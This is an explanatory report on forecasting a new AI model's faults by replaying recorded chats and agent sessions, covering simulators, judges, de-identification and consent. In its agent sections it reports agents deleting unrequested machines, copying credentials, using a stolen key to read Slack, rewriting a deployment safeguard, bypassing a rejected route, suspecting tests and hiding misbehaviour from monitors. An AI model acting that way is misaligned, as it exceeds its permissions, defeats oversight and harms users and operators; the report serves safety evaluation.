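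The rest of the record can still help in grading. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) describes a medical dialogue model that researchers tested on 400 recorded conversations between pharmacists and patients because they had no faithful user simulator. They used the later part of each conversation to work out what the pharmacist still needed to know, then scored whether the model's next question asked for it and whether the model stopped asking once nothing was missing.

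In the treasurer's case, the grader would know from the turn 8 complaint that one of the "duplicates" was a real member. The grader could then reward the candidate for asking, and nobody would have to send the candidate the complaint. But the answer key contains only what the original conversation revealed, so the candidate would get no credit for a useful question that the pharmacist never thought of.

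User simulators can go on for as many turns as the tester wants, but they have known weaknesses, such as writing far more than real people do. Zhu and colleagues tried to improve on the usual simulator by training one for each of five volunteers, using roughly 800 examples from that person's own conversations. They then replayed real conversations and asked a judge model which of two next messages the human wrote. The judge chose the trained simulator's message 56% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. When the simulator was a general model told to play the user, the judge chose its message only 18% of the time.

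That is a large improvement, but the judge compared messages at points in real conversations, before any divergence. The simulator has to respond after the conversation has left the record, when there is no human message to compare with. The five volunteers had also all talked to the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, while their simulators talked to 15 other models as well. The researchers do not assume that the training data covers every way a person might react to every model. Similar doubts arise in driving, where Zhang and colleagues argue that a traffic model can score well on existing tests by fitting the record closely, although those tests don't measure how it reacts to a car that leaves its path.

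Releasing the model to a small group is the only option that produces the user's real next message. Some developers first try shadow traffic, sending copies of live requests to the candidate without showing anyone its replies. The tianpan.co commentary *The Trace Replay Your New Model Cannot Trust* points out that this solves only part of the problem. The candidate works with current data and tools, but the user's message at turn 7 still responds to what the old model wrote at turn 6. A small release has a different drawback, since a fault that occurs a few times in 100,000 replies may not appear until many people have used the model.

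### One reply or many

OpenAI chose to simulate one reply, an approximation that Williams and colleagues say may not capture how the user and the model adapt to each other over several turns. In preliminary experiments with more turns, they found no meaningful improvement. But they don't report how many turns they ran, what simulated the user, or which faults they checked, so this is weak evidence by itself.

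But there are good reasons to believe it for ordinary chats. OpenAI samples user messages from every stage of real conversations, so its forecast already covers late turns. Most chats are short, which leaves little time to diverge. GPT-5.4 and its predecessor were also fairly similar, so the older model's histories were probably close to the ones GPT-5.4 would have produced. Each simulated turn also adds the simulator's own errors.

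Zhu's results from 16 models talking to simulated users offer some indirect support. A judge scored single replies from those conversations and, separately, whole conversations. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores, calculated from the published averages, is about 0.93, so single replies ranked the models in nearly the same order as whole conversations did.

In one exception, Qwen3-Max scored slightly higher than DeepSeek V3.2 on single replies (4.28 against 4.20) but lower on whole conversations (3.42 against 3.90). Some of the difference may come from the judge, because two other judge models agreed much less about whole conversations than about single replies. The tested models had also built the conversations themselves, so the comparison shows how well scores on single replies predict scores on whole conversations, but doesn't test the effect of a borrowed history.

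A test of one reply is weakest on faults that come from the model's own earlier actions. If the candidate deletes the second Anna Berg's row, the test records the deletion but not what happens when the treasurer notices. The candidate might restore the row and apologise, or insist that it never existed. A developer could test this by simulating one more exchange, in which the user only points out the mistake. That requires much less invention than simulating the rest of the conversation.

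A new model can also change how long conversations last. Suppose a forecast of 20 faults per 100,000 replies is exactly right. If people needed eight replies to finish a task with the old model, that rate means 160 faults per 100,000 conversations. If the new model asks more questions and they need 12 replies, the same rate means 240, so users encounter the fault 50% more often.

Some harms develop too slowly for either kind of test to detect. One of OpenAI's 20 faults is emotional reliance, which means encouraging harmful dependence on the assistant. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies, slightly below the previous model's rate of 12.6, but the real rate was 32.1. Williams and colleagues don't explain this error of about threefold. It was larger than the worst error they attribute to older prefixes, so the replay software must have caused at least some of it.

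Even a perfect forecast of how many replies encourage dependence wouldn't show how many people become dependent. Suppose the treasurer returns every week, and the assistant is helpful each time. After a few months she stops checking its totals and no longer asks the choir's auditor about anything odd. A grader could read every reply and find no fault. A 20-turn user simulation won't reproduce the change either, because it happens between conversations. To find out, a developer would have to follow the same people for months, by which time they would already be using the model.

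## Replaying agents whose tools change the outside world

A record doesn't include a user's answer to a reply they never received, or the result of a command the original agent never ran. The missing results are usually the bigger problem in agent work, because each command depends on what the earlier ones returned.

Suppose an engineer asked a coding agent in March to find out why a nightly export of invoices had failed. By June, her colleagues have fixed the code, the logging service has deleted the March logs, and her access to the database has expired. A candidate model given the same request in June can't observe the failure, read the March logs or query the database. Testers can rarely rebuild the whole environment as it was in March, because parts of it belong to other companies.

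The alternative is to connect the candidate model to the live systems, where its mistakes have real effects. OpenAI gives examples from its staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol. One employee had authorised the agent to delete three remote virtual machines. When the agent couldn't find their names where it looked, it picked three other machines without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be lost. In another session, the agent searched hidden folders for login credentials and copied them to a second machine to restart a job. A replay with live tools would run an untested model through thousands of sessions like these.

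Replaying with live tools can cause trouble even if the candidate behaves perfectly. Emails go out a second time, as the treasurer's payment reminders would have. Even reading data can change it, because a program that collects the next task from a queue often removes that task.

OpenAI has also become more cautious about live access in training. In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should train its most capable models without live internet access and should not rely on isolated environments alone to contain them.

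### A language model in place of the tools

A tool simulator is a language model that invents a result for each tool call, so the candidate can issue commands as usual without changing anything outside. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) found that models can write realistic results without access to the real environment when given the session so far, descriptions of the tools, an example session and the expected format.

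That work was about training agents, for which a plausible result may be good enough. A forecast needs more accurate results, because if the simulator accepts a command that the real system would have refused, the candidate can go on to do things it could not have done in real use.

Williams and colleagues therefore gave their simulator four aids:

- The original session, including what happened after the cut. The simulator can return the recorded result if the candidate issues the same command, and adapt it if the command is similar. It can also reproduce failures from that day, such as a service that was briefly down. This matters because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave.
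- The code as it stood at the time, in a container, which is an isolated environment for running software. It includes files that the engineer had not yet added to the project's saved history. The simulator can run commands there if they need no network, and return the real output.
- A searchable database of commands and results from other sessions, which shows what a particular tool's output usually looks like.
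- Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator can look things up without changing them.

The researchers tested this on the roughly 120,000 employee Codex sessions mentioned earlier. GPT-5.5 continued sessions recorded with GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.4 also simulated the tool results. As with ChatGPT, each replay covered one turn, but a Codex turn includes every command the agent runs before it hands the work back to the user, so one turn can require many simulated results.

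The invoice export shows how the aids work together. Suppose that in the record, GPT-5.4 began by running the export's 14 tests, and one failed because of a date format. The candidate starts with the same command. The simulator finds it in the original session and returns the recorded result, which still holds because the candidate hasn't changed anything yet. The candidate then fixes the date format differently from GPT-5.4 and runs the tests again. The recorded second result may no longer apply, so the simulator runs the tests in the container and returns the new result.

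Next the candidate, unlike GPT-5.4, concludes that old exports are filling up the cloud storage and orders the storage service to delete all those from before January.

| Aid | What it offers for the deletion |
|---|---|
| Original session | No such command, so no result to copy |
| Code in a container | The settings file that names the storage folder, but no way to carry out the deletion |
| Database of past calls | The usual form of the service's answer, one line for each deleted file |
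| Read-only access | A list of the folder, with 212 old exports in it |

The simulator writes 212 lines reporting deletions but deletes no files. The tester learns that the candidate deletes data without asking, which is one of OpenAI's examples of serious misbehaviour.

But much of that result is guesswork. The folder may have changed since March, and the real service might have refused the deletion because the engineer's account lacked permission. If the candidate lists the folder again, the read-only service still returns all 212 files, so the simulator has to keep track of the simulated deletion and leave them out. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the original session is less useful when the new model takes substantially different steps. Testers most need reliable results in those cases, because they want to learn how the new model behaves differently.

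The arrangement also depends on good isolation, because the candidate's commands really do run in the container, and only that isolation stops them from affecting outside systems.

### What the judge could and couldn't tell

To measure realism, Williams and colleagues gave a judge, also GPT-5.4, the shared prefix and two versions of the final turn, one recorded and one from the replay, in random order. They asked it to pick the recorded one. The judge chose the simulated turn in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator had no aids and in 49.5% when it had all four. Each aid the researchers tested separately seemed to help, and the gains added up.

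A judge that saw no difference would have to guess, and would choose the simulated turn half the time. That is why 50% counts as parity and not as a mediocre score. If the judge recognises the real turn in a share s of pairs and guesses in the rest, then

share of pairs where it picks the simulated turn = (1 − s) / 2

At 11.6%, s is about 77%, and at 49.5% it is 1%. OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra report the same kind of test, and the last column gives s for each result.

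| Test | Simulator's aids | Judge | Picked the simulated turn | Pairs really told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | None | GPT-5.4 | 11.6% | 77% |
| Williams and colleagues | All four | GPT-5.4 | 49.5% | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 system card | Original session and code | GPT-5.4 | 47.5% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 system card | All four | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Astra system card | Rebuilt code, others not listed | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.6% | 15% |

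The later judge did better, so part of the near-perfect result that Williams and colleagues reported probably came from a judge that missed things. Their simulator and judge were the same model and may have had the same blind spots. Software agents also rewrote the instructions over eight rounds, alternating between the simulator and the judge. This made the judge a stronger test, but it also tuned the simulator's instructions to get past that particular judge. The tested models changed as well, so the drop to 42% can't be attributed to the judge alone.

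GPT-5.4 wrote the real turn in each pair and GPT-5.5 wrote the simulated one, so the pairs differed in more than their tool results. A judge might spot an odd tool result in some pairs but prefer GPT-5.5's turn in just as many others because it reads better, and the average would still be about 50%. If GPT-5.4 continued its own sessions and the judge compared those turns with the real ones, the tools would be the main difference.

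A bigger limitation is that the judge looks for signs that a result was invented but can't check whether the result is right. "Removed 212 files" and "Permission denied" are equally believable replies to the deletion command. If the simulator returns the first, the candidate has deleted a customer's invoices. If it returns the second, the candidate may stop, ask the engineer, or look for a password that grants more access. A simulator could therefore fool every judge and still give a badly wrong estimate of how often the candidate behaves in these ways.

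### Checking simulated results against real ones

*MCP-Persona* (2026), a test of agents that use personal and office applications, compared simulated tools with real ones more directly. It simulated 14 tools from the office application Lark and checked them against 50 real sessions, half of which had failed. For each session, the simulator started with the data Lark must have contained beforehand, as inferred from the session itself. Any remaining difference therefore came from the simulated tool and not from different data.

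The simpler simulator they used for comparison returned generic error messages where the real server gave specific codes. Responses from their own simulator were roughly three times as close to the real ones on two measures of similar wording. An agent that reads "request failed" will probably try again, whereas one that reads "this account may not edit the calendar" might look for another account. A replay with vague errors can miss the second behaviour altogether.

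*AgentOrch* (2026) reports a test in which researchers took tool calls that had run on real services and repeated them one by one in a simulated version, with no model choosing the steps. The simulated tools had the same side effects as the real ones in 99.32% of cases, and the calls ran in the same way in 97.20%. These figures are high, but they cover only recorded calls, so they don't show what the simulator would return for the deletion that GPT-5.4 never tried.

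*Firefly* (2026), which generates training data from real online services, uses a stricter rule. Its simulator stores real calls and their results. If a new call means the same as a stored one, for example when the only difference is a plural search term, the simulator returns the stored result. Otherwise it returns an error, so the agent never receives an invented result.

They also measured how far agents strayed from the reference solution to each task. In successful runs, 75.8% of calls matched the reference exactly, while in failed runs, 66.8% of calls deviated from it in a major way. The failed agents may have made the wrong calls, but the simulator answers unfamiliar calls with errors, so an agent with a sound plan of its own could also fail because the store had no results for its calls. The published figures can't separate these two causes. In a replay of real use, returning errors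 for unfamiliar calls would favour candidates that work the way the old model did.

*EnvSimBench* (2026) tests the simulator itself. For each question, a language model is given the state of an environment and a command, and must predict the new state and the output. A program works out the correct answer, so the answer doesn't depend on another language model's judgment. This is the right way to test a forecast, but it works only for environments that someone can write as a program. The hardest systems to simulate are outside services whose inner workings the tester doesn't know.

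A developer could adapt the idea to its own records by withholding the recorded result of a command, having the simulator produce one with the remaining aids, and comparing the two. Williams and colleagues don't report such a test. The test would still be more informative about ordinary commands than unusual ones, because the records contain only the commands the old model chose to run.

### The GPT-5.5 forecasts and what became of them

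OpenAI published its first agent forecasts, made using the simulator with two aids, in the GPT-5.5 system card in April 2026. It had both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 continue the same employee sessions, and a monitor rated each final turn for misbehaviour from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse in several categories, almost entirely at low severity. It more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits that the user had set on code changes, or started acting when the user had only asked a question. Both models reached severity 3 in 0.01% of sessions, and neither reached 4.

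The comparison at severity 3 rests on very few cases. If the sample was about as large as the one in the later paper, 0.01% is roughly 12 sessions for each model. That is enough to conclude that such behaviour was rare, but not nearly enough to tell which model was worse.

To test the simulation, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own Codex sessions and compared the fault rates with the real ones. The rates matched "just about, within error bars", in OpenAI's words. The company used the same control for ChatGPT. Here the result supports the method, but only barely, and it gives little evidence of how well the simulation works for a candidate that takes actions GPT-5.4 wouldn't.

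OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a comparison of the GPT-5.5 agent forecasts with how the model later behaved when its employees used it. The closest thing to such a check is for GPT-5.6 Sol. The replay predicted that it would take more severity-3 actions than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI says it saw increases of similar size when it monitored real internal use. This is encouraging, but OpenAI didn't report the monitored rates, so outsiders can't tell how close the match was.

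The forecasts for both models also used some prefixes from employees' sessions with a nearly final version of the model under test. These prefixes make the replayed sessions more like the model's real work, but they are available only once a version of the model is already in use inside the company, so a true advance forecast could not include them.

### Half as many flags for GPT-6 Astra

The GPT-6 Astra system card (OpenAI, 2026) reports the largest published agent replay since then, in which Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continued 54,218 internal Codex tasks. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 (0.063%) and Sol received 73 (0.135%). If the two models were equally prone to actions flagged at this level, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. These rates can't be compared with the 0.01% for GPT-5.5, because OpenAI has since changed its severity levels and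 raised the number of categories it tracks from 6 to 11.

The simulator kept Astra's flagged actions from affecting real systems. One user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Another wanted an emergency change deployed, and Astra rewrote the safeguard that blocked unreviewed code from being deployed, then tried to deploy. With live tools, Astra would have read real messages, and the unreviewed code might have reached customers.

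In a third case, a user wanted fake accounts added to a test system. The normal route rejected the request, and Astra bypassed it by writing to the database directly. It is unclear from OpenAI's summary whether the rejection came from the original session or from the simulator. If the simulator produced it, the real system might have accepted the request, and Astra would have had no reason to bypass the normal route.

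The fall in flags may also be partly due to the monitor missing more misbehaviour. The monitor relies on the models' written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra's reasoning reveals its misbehaviour substantially less often than that of earlier models. OpenAI's monitor also reads the model's actions, so it would catch a deleted database, but it might miss a subtle overstatement of finished work. Not every category fell, as Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol.

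### Agents that suspect the simulation

In 9.6% of the replayed tasks, Astra's reasoning contained signs that it thought it was being tested, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. In the ChatGPT comparison, replays raised no more suspicion than real use. Here they seem to raise much more, and the simulated tools are an obvious possible cause.

OpenAI gives more weight to the judge's 42.6%, because several different models had produced the original sessions. That is fair, since Astra may be more suspicious in any setting. But the judge, like any outside detector, can't show what the acting model suspected. OpenAI could find out whether the 2.8% comes from the model or from the replay by measuring the rate in Sol's own real sessions. When all tasks where either model voiced suspicion are excluded, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags, so its lead doesn't depend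 on suspicion it wrote down.

The UK AI Security Institute faced a more serious version of this problem when it tested Astra on invented hacking exercises in which other language models simulated every tool. Astra attacked simulated versions of outside software projects. It often considered that the environment might not be real, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it. The institute doesn't yet know how much this affected what Astra did. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly worked out that nothing was real, the result would be much weaker evidence about how it behaves with live systems.

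An agent can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. According to the institute, in earlier security incidents other companies' models declared parts of a real environment to be simulated before they went beyond what they were allowed to do.

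## Removing identities from recorded conversations

Simulated tools can stop a replayed agent from emailing anyone, but the prefix still contains details about real people. The treasurer's conversation names the choir's members and shows who hasn't paid. Before replaying ChatGPT conversations, Williams and colleagues used software to de-identify them by removing links to users' accounts and any identifying information. Their paper doesn't name the software or explain what replaced the removed details.

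### From names to placeholders

De-identification usually takes three steps:

1. The company drops whatever ties the record to an account, such as the user's login or email address. It may substitute a random number so that it can still tell which conversations came from the same person.
2. Software searches the text for identifying details. Fixed patterns catch email addresses and phone numbers. Named entity recognition, which labels words as people, places, organisations or dates, catches many of the others.
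3. The software deletes each detail, covers it with a general label such as NAME, or swaps in a stand-in. A consistent stand-in stays the same throughout, so whoever is PERSON-1 in the first message is still PERSON-1 in the twelfth.

Suppose the treasurer had written this message, in which every detail is invented:

> I'm Marta Lind, treasurer of the Hallvik Chamber Choir. I've put Anna Berg's 1,450 kronor from 3 March under the other Anna Berg, our conductor, who has been away since her hip operation. Can you move it? My number is 070-555 01 23.

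After de-identification it might look like this, with the remaining clues in bold:

> I'm PERSON-1, **treasurer** of ORGANISATION-1. I've put PERSON-2's **1,450 kronor** from DATE-1 under **the other PERSON-2, our conductor**, who has been away since her **hip operation**. Can you move it? My number is PHONE-1.

The currency suggests Sweden, and the conductor suggests a choir or an orchestra. Anyone in the choir would immediately recognise all three women. A stranger could search the websites of Swedish choirs for a conductor who shares her name with a member. The most sensitive detail, the operation, concerns someone who may never have used the assistant.

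Adding more patterns to the software wouldn't solve this. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that nobody can specify in advance which parts of free text are private, because that depends on context. "Hip operation" is harmless in a general question about recovery times, but here it is part of one woman's medical history.

### What a reader can infer without names

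Language models are good at picking up such clues. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked them to infer eight traits, including age, income, location and occupation. The models' first guesses matched the researchers' labels up to 85% of the time. One commenter had complained about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 correctly placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns. The models could still infer many traits after anonymisation software had processed the text.

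A few traits together can identify a person even without a name. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested this on WildChat conversations in *A False Sense of Privacy*. They imagined an attacker who knows three facts about someone, as a fellow choir member might, and uses them to search a de-identified collection. They measured how much of the original information the best match revealed.

After a commercial tool from Microsoft blanked out identifiers, the attacker still found the right conversation 82% of the time, compared with 97% in the untouched text. About 74% of the information was still available, compared with 85% for the untouched text, which scored below 100% because the search and the scoring are both imperfect. The tool therefore removed about an eighth of what the attacker could have learned.

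WildChat was published with identifiers already removed, so the tool had little left to find. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much of a conversation remains once the names are gone than of how well such tools catch names.

### From anonymous text to a named person

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals, including 125 scientists, about their use of AI. The company had redacted some details. Within weeks, *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) showed that an ordinary model with web search could identify some of the scientists.

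Li first had a model pick out the 24 interviews that mentioned published work. An agent then searched for publications that matched each description and rated its confidence in each match. Seven matches received the top rating, and Li accepted six after checking them by hand. Some of the matched works were theses, which have only one author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

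Some interviewees had doubted their own skills, criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that might break their institutions' rules. Anthropic replied to Li that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Later studies used similar agents on other texts:

| Study | Text | People named | Main reason for caution |
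|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 24 interviews with scientists | 6 | No participant confirmed a match |
| Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* | 33 interviews from the same set | 9, plus 2 probably wrong | No participant confirmed a match |
| The same study | 338 profiles from the forum Hacker News | 226, plus 25 wrong | These users had openly linked their real names, which the researchers then removed |
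| Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* | 30 ChatGPT conversations | 1 | The logs came from a group of at most 12 people |

Lermen and colleagues matched Hacker News accounts against LinkedIn profiles. When they allowed about one wrong answer in a hundred, their method identified 45.1% of users, compared with 0.1% for a classical method without a language model. They acknowledge that people who link their real names are probably easier to find than people who try to hide.

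The ChatGPT case is the closest to a replay. From 1,916 sessions, Ko and colleagues had a model select 30 that raised privacy concerns. They replaced names, email addresses and file paths with placeholders and gave all 30 sessions to an agent with web access. The agent combined a rough location, an employer, a research topic and the dates of events with public career histories, and correctly named a member of the researchers' own group.

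One person is too few to estimate a rate, but the case shows why it is risky to link a user's conversations under a random number. Each conversation may be vague, but together they describe one person's life. Users also reveal more to an assistant than to a search engine, because the assistant asks follow-up questions. In several of Li's cases, the details that made a project recognisable came from answers to the interviewer's follow-up questions.

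*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) gives the best available estimate of how often such attacks succeed. The three researchers, one of whom had carried out the first attack, ran it on all 1,250 interviews. For 53 of them, about 4%, they found verifiable evidence pointing to one person or a small group. Interviews about people's work are probably more revealing than most chats. But if even one in a thousand ChatGPT conversations were as revealing as those 53, OpenAI's sample of 1.3 million would contain 1,300 of them.

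The risk also depends on who can read the text. A company that keeps its records private already has the users' account details, so de-identification mainly protects users from curious employees and leaks. Once a collection is published, anyone can try to identify the users in it, now or later with better models.

### Stronger rewriting

The same three researchers tested whether rewriting could protect the 53 interviews. In their method, AURA, a model first searches the web and lists the details in an interview that could identify the speaker. A model then rewrites the text until it can no longer infer those details. The software finds which passages changed, and a model writes several replacements for only those passages. AURA chooses the version that reveals the least, and breaks ties by choosing the one that loses the least content.

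To measure that loss, the researchers paired facts about each speaker's background with things the speaker had said, then counted how many of the 4,758 pairs a judge model could still recover. They compared AURA with simpler methods, including Presidio, a free Microsoft tool for finding names and other identifiers. Each range in the table covers three attacking models.

| Method | Interviews re-identified, out of 53 | Content kept |
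|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite, short instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewriting to hide eight fixed traits | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with traits chosen for each interview | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Random word replacement, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |
| Random word replacement, loosest setting | 4–10 | 59.3% |

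The methods in the last two rows use differential privacy, which adds controlled randomness to limit how much any single word of the original can affect the output. It is the only technique in the table with a mathematical guarantee, but its output is useless at the strictest setting.

Presidio kept nearly all of the interviews' content, including enough to identify between 49% and 75% of the speakers, depending on the model used for the attack. All 53 interviews were chosen because an attack had already worked on them, so Presidio would do better on ordinary text. Li and colleagues list WildChat and SWE-chat among the collections that relied on tools like Presidio. AURA protected far more people but lost about a quarter of the content, and it has no guarantee against stronger attackers.

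### How missing details change the test

After identities are removed, a replayed conversation should still lead the candidate model to make the mistakes it would have made with the original text. In the treasurer's conversation, two members share a name, so the model could confuse them. Giving them different replacement names would remove that source of error.

| What replaces the names | What the candidate sees | Effect on the test |
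|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Rows of payments without names | Her request makes no sense |
| One label for everyone | Every member is called NAME | Most of the sheet looks like duplicates |
| One stand-in for each name | Two members called PERSON-2 | The trap survives, but the sheet looks artificial |
| One stand-in for each person | PERSON-2 and PERSON-3 | The trap disappears |
| An invented name for each real one | Two members called Karin Holm | The trap survives and the sheet looks normal |

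The fourth option would make the candidate seem safer than it is, even though it looks the most careful. Invented names work best here, but the software has to replace each name the same way everywhere, including in file names, tool results and the assistant's earlier replies. If it misses the phrase "both Annas" in turn 5, the candidate may be unable to tell who the phrase refers to.

Rewriting can also change what counts as a good reply. Age is one of the eight traits that the repeated-rewriting method hides. If a 14-year-old asks how to meet an adult they know from the internet, the right answer depends on the user's age. If the rewritten version says only "a young person", the model might give a reply that passes in the replay but would be a serious fault in the real conversation.

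Xin and colleagues measured some of the damage that removing identities did to WildChat. A judge model rated the coherence of the text from 1 to 5. Untouched conversations scored 4.09, those processed by the commercial tool 3.59, and those that a model had cleaned and paraphrased 3.48. The researchers also compared the mix of topics before and after, on a scale where 1 means an identical mix and 0 means a mix as far from the original as an even spread over all topics. The commercial tool scored 0.96 and paraphrasing 0.57. A forecast from the paraphrased conversations would therefore describe a different mix of use, even if every conversation still read well.

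No published study seems to have measured how de-identification affects fault rates, but OpenAI's results give some indirect evidence. GPT-5.2 was given the original messages when it wrote its real replies, and de-identified messages when it wrote its replayed ones. Its reasoning mentioned being in a test no more often in the replays, so whatever replaced the names doesn't seem to have made it suspect a test. The detector's similar verdicts on real and replayed conversations are less informative, because OpenAI had de-identified both before running the detector.

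The control in which a model answers its own old conversations also includes any effect of de-identification. The median error in that control was small for GPT-5.5, so the effect on a typical fault is probably small too. It could be larger for particular faults, such as fabricated facts, which OpenAI suspected its grader of flagging wrongly because of de-identification. De-identification can also lead a model to really fabricate something, such as a name when it has to address a letter to PERSON-1.

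To measure how placeholders affect a model's behavior, a developer could prepare the same prefixes twice, once with placeholders and once with realistic invented names, and compare the model's fault rates on the two versions. Nobody would need to restore the real names.

### Keeping people from reading the records

Since de-identification is imperfect, companies also limit who sees the text. In OpenAI's ChatGPT study, models graded the replies, and Williams and colleagues reported only totals and statistical comparisons, such as a rate of 39 hateful replies per 100,000, which doesn't describe any one user.

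Totals also show little about what went wrong. An engineer who learns that lying about tools has tripled needs examples to find the cause, and someone has to read a few replies to notice that a grader is misjudging them. Graders' written explanations need protection too, because they may quote the user. Publishing only totals does not protect the conversations the company stores.

Clustering systems such as Anthropic's Clio give more detail than totals. A language model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see descriptions of the groups. They might learn that many people ask for help with club accounts, without seeing the treasurer's messages. The descriptions can show a developer whether its replay sample matches current use. But a candidate model can't continue a conversation from a group description, so the replay still needs the original text.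 Hiding very small groups to protect the people in them also hides faults that have happened only once or twice.

A third approach is to replace the records with synthetic ones. Xin and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on WildChat and had it write new conversations. An attacker could recover only 17% of the original information, compared with 85% from the unaltered text. But the topic score fell to 0.63 and coherence to 3.28. Adding differential privacy, even at a loose setting, cut coherence to 1.86.

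A current model would write far more fluently, and the researchers could have controlled the mix of topics. But the main reason to replay records is that real people wrote them, and synthetic messages would still come from a model. For tests inside a company, light de-identification with automatic grading seems a better compromise. Public collections need heavier rewriting, which will probably make forecasts based on them less accurate.

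### What the candidate's reply can give away

Cleaning the prefix isn't enough, because the candidate model adds new text. The model may state something the user only implied, such as where she lives or that she is ill. It may even identify someone without being asked.

Ko and colleagues tested this with pairs of invented tables, one with identities and one without, in which exactly one person appeared in both. The agents received ordinary requests, such as finding out whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 still linked the anonymous record to the right person in 77% of cases, o4-mini in 40% and GPT-5 in 13%. Real conversations rarely come with a second table like this, so these rates don't carry over to replays, but the results do show that a model can expose someone while carrying out an ordinary request.

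An instruction to protect privacy cut Claude 4.5's rate to 7%, while its score on the task fell from 0.97 to 0.92. A tester can't simply add that instruction to a replay unless the product's system prompt also contains it. It is safer to de-identify the candidate's reply, reasoning and tool calls before anyone stores or reads them.

Giving the candidate model tools can also expose identities. A model with a working browser might search for a Swedish choir whose conductor has had a hip operation. Even with read-only access, the query would reach an outside company, and the results might supply the name that the software had removed. A simulated search avoids both problems.

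The simulator can also leak personal information. Williams and colleagues gave their simulator a database of past tool results, but only for replaying the sessions of OpenAI's own employees. If the database held customers' records, the simulator could copy one person's address or invoice into the replay of another person's conversation, so the database would need the same cleaning as the prefixes.

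## Consent and legal permission to replay people's records

De-identified records contain clues to people's identities, so it still matters what those people agreed to. OpenAI has replayed records from ChatGPT users, WildChat contributors, and its own employees.

### What each group agreed to

For the ChatGPT study, Williams and colleagues took conversations from users who allow OpenAI to improve its models with their data. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026) says that the company may train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out. Someone who has never opened the settings page therefore counts as allowing it, and OpenAI can't distinguish them from someone who read about the option and was glad to help.

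WildChat's contributors, by contrast, explicitly agreed to have their conversations published. Their permission was clearer, but publication is riskier, because anyone can download the conversations and contributors who change their minds can't recall the copies. Still, people who agree to publication can expect strangers to find new uses for the text, including replay.

Williams and colleagues do not mention giving this choice to the OpenAI employees whose Codex sessions they replayed. Employers can usually inspect work done on their own systems, and OpenAI's staff probably understand replay better than most people. But an employee who objects may not want to say so, which is why European regulators rarely accept an employee's consent as freely given. An employer in the EU would normally need another legal ground. Work sessions can also reveal how often people make mistakes or how late they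 work, so a company should at least rule out using the sessions to judge its staff.

### Settings at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

The three companies' terms for personal accounts look similar but treat older conversations differently. The table draws on the OpenAI page above, OpenAI's other help pages, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

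| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on chats | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, while the "Keep activity" setting is on |
| After the user switches it off | No training on new conversations | No new training runs on old or new conversations | No training on future chats, unless the user sends feedback |
| After the user deletes a chat | Gone within 30 days, unless OpenAI has already de-identified it and detached it from the account | Gone from storage within 30 days | Chats that human reviewers have read stay for up to three years |
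| Storage for model improvement | No fixed limit | Up to five years, de-identified | 18 months by default, longer for reviewed chats |

All three companies give safety as a reason for using chats. OpenAI tells users that their content helps improve its models' "general capabilities and safety", and Google lists safety and accuracy as aims. But the companies' pages mostly describe training, and users would have to infer that a company might also run their old conversations through an unreleased model.

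Replaying a chat doesn't train a model, so a user who switches off the training setting has not literally refused replay. OpenAI applied its setting to the replay study anyway. Google tells users that their Gemini settings don't control its use of chats to create anonymised data for improving its services. A company that considered its replay records anonymous could argue that no setting applied to them.

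Feedback is another exception. ConductAtlas, which publishes side-by-side copies of company policies, has Anthropic's policy from July 2026. Under that policy, if a user rates a reply, Anthropic may store the whole conversation and use it even if the user has opted out of training. It keeps these conversations for five years. Anthropic collected the conversations for its replay tests on suicide and self-harm this way. A user who clicks "thumbs down" on a bad reply may well want the company to fix the problem, but may not realise that the click shares the whole conversation.

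Terms can also change while a record is kept. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy ruled out training on conversations, with exceptions such as those flagged for safety review. Anthropic (2025) announced new terms and gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to choose whether to allow training. According to TechYes, which reposted a news report, the pop-up had a large "Accept" button and a training switch already set to "On". Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* describes the change as a move to opt-out. Anthropic applied the new terms only to new or resumed chats, which is fairer than applying them to all chats. However, a user who reopens an old conversation may bring it under the new terms without noticing.

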